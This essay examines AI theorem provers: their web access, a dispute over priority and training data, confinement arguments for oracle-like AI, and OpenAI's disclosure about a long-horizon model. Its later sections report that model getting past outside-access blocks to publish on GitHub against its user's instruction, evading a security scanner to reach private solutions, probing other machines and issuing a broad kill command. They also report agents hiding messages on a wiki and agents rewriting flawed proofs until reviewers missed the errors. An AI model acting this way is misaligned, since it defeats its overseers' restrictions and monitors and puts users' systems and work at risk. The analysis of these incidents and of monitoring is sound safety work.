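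The agents reached their proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first one started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the effort at OpenAI, estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that, according to OpenAI, a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

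People chose what to attempt, decided when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, and moved ideas between groups. OpenAI says the later prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. But a person writing prompts can introduce an outside idea even if no agent opens a web page.

### What a cached copy keeps out

If 10,000 agents with live access each opened one page a minute (a made-up rate for illustration), they would send 10,000 requests a minute to outside servers, many of them probably to the same few sites. Agents that read a stored copy send those sites no requests. They also can't leak a lemma to outsiders by including it in a web address, or leave their searches on a commercial site for other agents to find.

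A live site can also detect an AI agent and show it a page that human visitors never see, or change the next page in response to what the agent does. A stored page is the same for every agent that reads it, and if the operator keeps the copy, investigators can later read exactly what the agents read. This protection is incomplete, because a site could have detected the program that made the copy and given it a special page to store.

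A cached copy also leaves out pages published after it was made, whether they contain answers or useful research. The cutoff date could matter a great deal for Navier–Stokes. For example, Epoch AI's offline collection of papers stops at 2022, so it would exclude Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's 2023 result.

The cache's operator still receives the agents' searches, which may reveal a promising approach. This is harmless when OpenAI runs its own agents on its own copy, but an outside mathematician who uses a similar service may be giving their searches to a company that also runs provers.

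### What still gets through

A cached copy can still contain planted instructions and published solutions, and using one doesn't limit contact between agents. The Navier–Stokes agents sent each other 2.7 million messages over the 88 hours, or about 500 a minute. If one agent picks up a false claim or a planted instruction from a stored page, it can pass it to agents that never opened the page. When staff use Codex to summarize a group's ideas, the summary can also spread the claim to other groups.

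All this communication also makes it hard to trace an idea. An agent may read a technique in a paper and describe it to another agent without naming the paper, and the second agent may then use it in the proof. A full reading of the Navier–Stokes record would be impossible for people. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model generates one at a time. Assuming three quarters of a word per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

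```
130 billion × 0.75 ÷ 250  =  390 million minutes
                          =  6.5 million hours
                          ≈  3,250 working years
```

A list of the pages the agents opened would be far shorter, and a program could search it for particular papers, as researchers did with Aletheia's logs.

OpenAI's announcement contains no such list and describes the copy only as a cached version of the internet. It does not state the copy's date, which sites it covered, or whether OpenAI filtered the pages or updated them during the run. Outsiders therefore can't tell which recent papers the agents could have read, whether the agents had full papers or only abstracts, or whether they could read informal discussions between mathematicians.

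OpenAI also doesn't say in the announcement whether the agents' code could reach the network, which would have let them bypass the cache. It says it monitored and isolated the agents as it does in all its frontier model evaluations, which suggests that it restricted their code too.

### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, collaborated in a personal capacity. They used several AI models, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to extend Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof that the Euler equations can develop a singularity under a smooth force. They wanted to write a more readable paper, but published rough versions of their work on the night of 7 September because, Buckmaster said, word of their progress had reached OpenAI.

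OpenAI agrees that rumours prompted its effort. It says it later realized that the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had not solved a Millennium problem. Axios quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was "curious if ours could do it too".

Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of the pair's progress and then adopted the method they were using. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* quotes his claim that "almost nobody" else was working on that approach. He also alleges that Bubeck wanted to remove Alpöge as an author of a proposed paper because Alpöge works for a competitor. In Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*, Bubeck calls the allegations "false and inflammatory" and says he followed academic norms. OpenAI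 says it finished its proof before contacting the pair to offer a joint announcement recognizing their priority. It says it then learned that their result was about the Euler equations, and it recognizes their priority for the version with a force.

The two sides also describe the mathematics differently. OpenAI says its proofs differ significantly from the pair's, and Altman wrote that the approaches appear to be different. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck said that the model had solved its Euler problem by totally different means, but the magazine reports that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Bubeck denied that the pair's work had influenced the proof, saying, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models."

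The similarity between the methods is weak evidence of copying, because both efforts relied heavily on the same published work. OpenAI's agents could have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers in the cache or learned the approach in training. OpenAI can also explain why its agents tried a force at all, since it had assigned every version of the problem to some group. Buckmaster finds the timing suspicious because very few people had chosen this approach. But the timing could come entirely from the rumours, which OpenAI admits. A rumour that somebody has solved a problem makes the problem more attractive to attempt, even if the rumour contains no mathematics.

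Web access has little bearing on the dispute. The pair's papers appeared online two days after OpenAI's agents had finished the Navier–Stokes proof, so the agents could not have read them even with live web access. The table lists other ways the pair's work could have influenced the result.

| Possible route | Would a cached copy block it? | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Agents read the finished papers online | Yes, but the papers were not online yet | Neither staff nor agents saw the work before its release |
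| Someone looks up the pair's Codex sessions | No | Nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem |
| The model learns from data derived from those sessions | No | Unlikely, but OpenAI cannot rule it out |
| Staff hear rumours and choose the problem accordingly | No | This happened |
| Staff put the pair's ideas into prompts | No | This did not happen, and OpenAI offered to show the pair its prompts |

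### What "de-identified" leaves open

Only OpenAI can inspect the data that would show whether the pair's private work reached the model through training. In its announcement, the company wrote that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped to improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) attributes the sentence to OpenAI's "initial account", which suggests that the company has since changed its wording. The article also stresses that no evidence proves the pair's private work trained the model. Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone.

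De-identification removes details that could identify a person. The Indian Express' *Navier-Stokes problem* points out that it does not necessarily remove the ideas, and that OpenAI's exact process is not publicly clear. For a mathematician, the ideas matter more than the name. If someone types a new lemma into Codex and OpenAI deletes their name and email address, the lemma remains, and a model trained on the text could learn it.

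The dates allow for this possibility. The pair had their Euler proof by 22 August, and OpenAI says it had been training its new model since 28 August. OpenAI's Euler result is weak evidence against it. OpenAI's agents solved the version without a force, while a model that had learned the pair's proof might be expected to solve the version with one. The evidence is weak because a model can learn a technique from one proof and apply it to a different problem.

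OpenAI could narrow the question by searching the training data for passages from the pair's drafts, preferably with an outside reviewer present. An exact match would show that the model had trained on them. Finding no match would be less conclusive, because another model might have rewritten the drafts before they entered the training data. Rerunning the whole effort with a model trained without data from the pair's sessions would be a better test, but the original run alone cost millions of dollars.

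### Putting unpublished work into AI tools

A researcher's account settings affect what a company may do with a draft. Axios reports that OpenAI does not train on material from enterprise customers by default, and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. These settings can reduce the risk from training, but they don't prevent a colleague from mentioning the work to someone at an AI company.

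Andreas Thom, another mathematician, has asked whether his private ChatGPT conversations informed an earlier OpenAI result. According to The Indian Express, an OpenAI researcher told him "that did not happen". Thom replied that this did not clarify whether OpenAI had trained a model on them. A researcher may know that nobody looked up the conversations without knowing what the model learned from them.

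Vijay Keswani, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, told the newspaper that terms of service may permit de-identified use without researchers knowingly agreeing to it. They might accept that their conversations help improve a product in general, but not that their ideas help the company publish the result first. OpenAI can also spend far more on computing than an academic can, so even a small hint could let it finish first.

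Some mathematicians may respond by keeping their work to themselves. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November after almost 12 years of work. He avoided AI partly because he did not fully trust it with his ideas, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Understanding AI argues that if everyone behaved as OpenAI did, mathematicians would have to keep their results secret until they were ready to publish. Provers would then also have less new work to search, because an index or a cache can only hold what people have made public.

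### Search access in other large claims

Anthropic gave a more detailed record for one part of an earlier result. The Riemann hypothesis predicts that, apart from a well-understood set, all zeros of the Riemann zeta function (the inputs for which its value is 0) lie on one line. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proven minimum share of the zeros outside that set that lie on the line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent.

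Anthropic also published the log of one of the agents involved, with notes. According to the notes, this agent never called a web or search tool, and all its citations came from memory. This is more useful than a general description of the tools, which wouldn't show whether or how often a system used them.

But the log covers one of several agents and leaves out the model's private reasoning. As with Aletheia's logs, readers also can't tell from it what the model learned in training. Claude wrote the notes afterwards, though they cite log entries so that readers can check them.

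On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, about 17 million lines of Lean, which he had developed with an internal version of Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative certified the statement and the proof a day later. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and separate checkers then validated the proof. As of early December, no journal had published a complete version in ordinary mathematical prose, and the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

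International Business Times describes the checks in detail but does not mention whether Claude could search the web or a collection of papers. Knowing this would help to establish which earlier work deserves credit, because early reviewers said the proof draws on a wide range of results in modern number theory. Alpöge may not be able to trace every idea himself, since Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* quotes him as presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

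The same information matters for OpenAI's October release, though for a different reason. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* describes hundreds of solutions to previously unsolved problems, which could take some time to confirm. A forgotten solution is much more likely to exist for at least one of hundreds of problems than for a problem as closely studied as Navier–Stokes or the Riemann hypothesis. Readers therefore need to know what the system could search, up to what date, and which pages it opened, and this information can only come from OpenAI's records.

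## Acting on the outside world: OpenAI's long-horizon model

The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 also worked on other tasks inside the company. In one, it published a result on a public website although it was told to post results only to a workplace chat. A prover that can only look up lemmas and send proofs to a kernel has no obvious way to publish anything. Writers on AI safety discussed such confined systems long before language models could prove hard theorems, mainly as a way to get useful answers from an untrusted AI.

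### An AI that can only answer

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) discusses an Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) notes that "oracle" can also mean something more modest, a module that people or programs query about one subject. Today's provers are closer to such a module, but the safety argument concerns an AI far more capable than people.

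*Relevant limited AI* describes an extremely constrained system that sits in a shielded box and may output only formal proofs of theorems that people give it. A simple verifier in a sandbox checks each proof, outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 otherwise, and then discards the proof. The system does not know the verifier's exact code. The article suggests that people might be able to foresee every kind of action open to such a constrained system.

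If the verifier works correctly, the system can't convince anyone of a false theorem. It can only withhold a proof of a true one, which produces the same 0 as an honest failure. Suppose people submit ten theorems and the system can prove four of them. It can choose which of the four to confirm, so it has

```
2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible outputs
```

and none of the 16 contains a false claim. An ordinary chatbot that answers the same ten questions in prose can write almost anything.

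*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* extends this design to all problems in the class NP, which are yes-or-no questions where a computer can quickly check a "yes" given the right evidence. One example is whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring countries match. The system supplies a colouring, the checker tests every border, and people learn only that a colouring exists.

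Inside such a box, a prover gains little from influencing people, because persuasion changes neither whether the kernel accepts a proof nor what the library contains. A natural-language prover can gain more from persuasion, because people or other models judge its work. For example, some agents in Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician kept rewriting a flawed argument until the reviewers no longer detected the error.

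### Objections to the argument

More computing power would still help a prover by letting it try more proofs. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a thought experiment in which people ask an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. The idea may go back to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) sets out the reasoning behind such stories in two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources. If both are right, a very capable system given a harmless mathematical goal may still pursue it by harmful means.

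In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to theorems offered in support of the claim that AI systems will seek power. He applies them to a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares and to another by Alexander Turner and colleagues. If his challenges succeed, those theorems do not establish the claim, though it could still be true.

A prover that can send out only proofs cannot acquire hardware, however useful the hardware would be, so the case for confinement holds whoever is right about motives. But it assumes that the confinement works and that the verifier has no exploitable flaw. Armstrong and his co-authors warn that controlling even an Oracle AI is a considerable challenge.

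A second objection is that a strictly confined prover may not be worth building. *Relevant limited AI* points out that nobody has proposed a plan for saving the world that requires only knowing which theorems are provable. Mathematicians would also find the design frustrating because it discards the proof. From a single digit of output, they would have learned that the unit distance conjecture is false, but not that tools from algebraic number theory could disprove it.

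Real provers therefore return the whole proof, usually with explanations, and many also run code and search the web. Each addition makes the prover more useful and gives it another way to affect something outside the box.

### What OpenAI disclosed in July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the unit distance model behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. This long-horizon model was trained to work on one task without supervision for hours, days or longer. It is also general-purpose, so OpenAI's staff could give it programming and research tasks as well as mathematics.

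Earlier models generally stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the restricted environment where an AI system runs code. The new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

The first example comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which people compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's model found an improvement to the training method. Its user had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions are to submit results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent about an hour getting past restrictions meant to block outside access, then opened pull request 287, a public proposal to add its work to the project.

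The effect of those instructions was close to that of a prompt injection, because the model followed text in the task's materials over what the user had said. But nobody had planted them to mislead an AI, and human participants are supposed to follow them. OpenAI does not say whether the user had also told the model to follow the benchmark's other rules. If so, the model had two conflicting instructions from its user and chose the wrong one. That would explain why it tried to post on GitHub, but not why it worked around a barrier to do so.

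In the second example, a user asked the model to solve a problem. The model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to retrieve them from the system that ran the evaluation. When a security scanner blocked the first attempt, the model worked around it. Its reasoning and its comments to the user both described this as a way to avoid the scanner. OpenAI does not say whether the model obtained the solutions.

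Both examples are serious, but they do not show how common such behaviour was. OpenAI selected them and does not report the number of sessions or the share that went wrong.

### How the GitHub post spread

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but several participants had already read it and used the method in their own submissions, though they had never agreed to work with the model. According to OpenAI, six successive records cite the pull request, with 3,030, 2,990, 2,930, 2,925, 2,900 and 2,890 training steps.

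Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 set the record of 2,930 steps while the AI company Prime Intellect was testing it on the speedrun. OpenAI says that Opus used the discoveries in the pull request and credited it in the final submission.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) shows how an idea can spread this way. For two weeks, the company let Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 work on the benchmark using spare computers, and the agents did about 10,000 training runs. They could change settings such as the optimizer (the rule that updates the model's weights), but not the model or its training data. They could also read the other participants' pull requests.

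The agents depended heavily on that reading. They were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but neither improved on the baseline when Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check. The company concluded that the agents needed new records from people to keep improving. One useful public post can help agents like these more than days of their own experiments.

OpenAI's model had posted a method called PowerCool. It concerns the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Training usually ends with a cooldown, in which the learning rate falls. In a simple cooldown it falls in a straight line, while in a power-law cooldown it follows a power of the time remaining. With a power of 1.2, for example, the rate halfway through the cooldown would be:

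```
straight line:   0.5    = 50% of the starting rate
power of 1.2:    0.5¹·² ≈ 44% of the starting rate
```

Prime Intellect's write-up doesn't mention pull request 287, but both agents' best setups in the final round included a learning-rate power of 1.2, which isn't in the setups listed for earlier rounds. Prime Intellect had started that round after the human record overtook its agents. PowerCool may therefore have reached GPT-5.5 as well as Opus, either directly or through other people's submissions.

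The company also describes Opus as beating a "human baseline" of 2,990 steps. But OpenAI lists the 2,990-step record among those that cite its model's post, so the baseline already included an AI system's idea. Comparisons between people and AI become hard to interpret once each can read and reuse the other's work.

It is unclear how much PowerCool contributed to any of the six records, because the winning setups combined many methods and a citation does not measure how much each one added. In a thank-you message that Prime Intellect published, Claude named nine pull requests, not including number 287, and called three of them the backbone of its final setup.

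Prime Intellect published its account on 14 May, so the model must have posted before then, at least 67 days before OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI does not say whether it told the participants during that time that an AI system had posted the method against its instructions.

In this case the method worked, and anyone could check it by running the training again. New records on the benchmark also had to pass a statistical test that rules out lucky runs. A bad idea would probably have wasted some computing time and then disappeared. A lemma that a prover posts with a Lean proof would be similarly easy to check. A false lemma posted in prose could spread further, because other provers may cite it and people may build on it before an expert finds the error.

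### When reading access becomes writing access

Reading a web page means sending a request, and the text of that request can become public, as the agents' searches did in Anthropic's BrowseComp tests. Two other incidents involved far more activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in a security evaluation turned a software download service into a message board and then broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits on a public programming wiki and attributed them, on circumstantial evidence, to OpenAI agents using it to exchange messages.

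A site that accepts edits or comments poses a more direct problem, because a system with live access may be able to post there as any user would. One example is the comment section of Bloom's Erdős problems site, where van Doorn posted his construction. If a prover posted its partial results there, mathematicians could build on them and other provers could retrieve them. This might speed up research, but the prover's operator might not want the results published, and readers might not know that a machine wrote them.

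Cached access avoids this problem, but it offers little protection if the system can get past the restrictions on the rest of its environment, as OpenAI's model did.

### What the disclosure implies for theorem provers

The speedrun was not a theorem-proving task. OpenAI describes the second task only as "a problem", so it may or may not have involved mathematics. The disclosure gives no example of unwanted behaviour during the work on the unit distance conjecture.

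In the GitHub case, OpenAI had tried to block outside access, and the model worked around the restriction because it was already trying to submit its result. The case therefore doesn't show that web access gives a model new goals. A model with ordinary web access and no reason to post anything might never have caused a problem.

There is also no sign that the model pursued influence for its own sake. It followed the benchmark's instructions on where to post, and the later records were a side effect. Its attempt to retrieve private solutions fits instrumental convergence better, since those solutions would have helped it complete the task. But looking for solutions is very different from seeking power over people, and one attempt cannot settle the disagreement between Bostrom and Thorstad.

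However, the same general model did both the mathematics and the speedrun. OpenAI had trained it to keep working for long periods, which helps with a proof that takes days and many failed attempts. The company says this persistence also gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A prover built on such a model would probably be just as persistent in its mathematical work.

The second example also has a counterpart in theorem proving. If a prover's only aim is a proof that the kernel accepts, a copied proof serves as well as its own. On FirstProof, a persistent enough system might have spent its time looking for a way to read the organizers' encrypted answers. A truly open problem may have no solution to steal, but a rival's unpublished draft could be just as useful.

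Developers also have reasons to train for more persistence. Prime Intellect complains that Claude repeatedly stopped to ask for directions despite instructions to carry on, which left about 22 hours idle in the first run. GPT-5.5 almost never stopped, though it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. Stopping was mostly a nuisance in these runs, but a model that stops and asks when it meets a barrier is safer than one that looks for a way around it. Training a model not to stop unnecessarily may also make it less likely to stop and ask at a barrier.

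The disclosure is therefore more relevant to how much an operator can rely on restrictions than to whether provers should search the web. A fairly weak sandbox will contain a model that gives up when a request fails, but it may not contain one that spends an hour looking for a flaw, even if the operator has given that model only a local copy of Mathlib.

### OpenAI's safeguards and the replay test

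After these incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and changed both the model and the system around it. It built new evaluations from the observed failures, because its existing tests had missed them. It also gave users a better view of what the model had done during a long session and more control over the model.

OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a session went on. Training the model to remember them kept its actions closer to the user's intent for longer. This could help in cases like the GitHub post, if the model had lost track of the instruction to use only Slack. It seems less likely to help with the scanner, since the model wrote that it was avoiding a restriction.

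The main new safeguard is a monitor that follows the whole session instead of judging each action separately. Checking each step is enough for a formal proof, because valid steps make a valid proof. But a model's actions can each look acceptable and still lead to a result that its user would never have approved. When the monitor detects signs of this, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue.

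To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity.

In one of those missed cases, the model started another coding agent with fewer restrictions than the job required. In another, after a computing resource disappeared, it began exploring its user's other machines. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. In a third, when some programs got stuck, it issued a command to stop every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran.

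Some people would not call all of these low-severity. The third did no harm only because the command failed to run. On a shared machine, it could have destroyed hours of someone's work. A prover that ended its own Lean processes this way might lose part of a long formalization.

The test has other limits. OpenAI gives no counts, so outsiders can't calculate what share of unwanted actions the monitor caught. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, partly because of chance and partly because OpenAI could not recreate the original conditions exactly. All the tasks came from failures OpenAI already knew about, so the test is better evidence of whether the monitor would catch those failures again than of whether it would catch a new kind.

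OpenAI then restored limited internal access. In the July disclosure, it said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It had deliberately made the first version cautious and was still adjusting the safeguards to interrupt users less often. When a prover runs overnight, each false alarm could stop it for hours until someone reads the log, which gives its operator a reason to make the monitor less sensitive.
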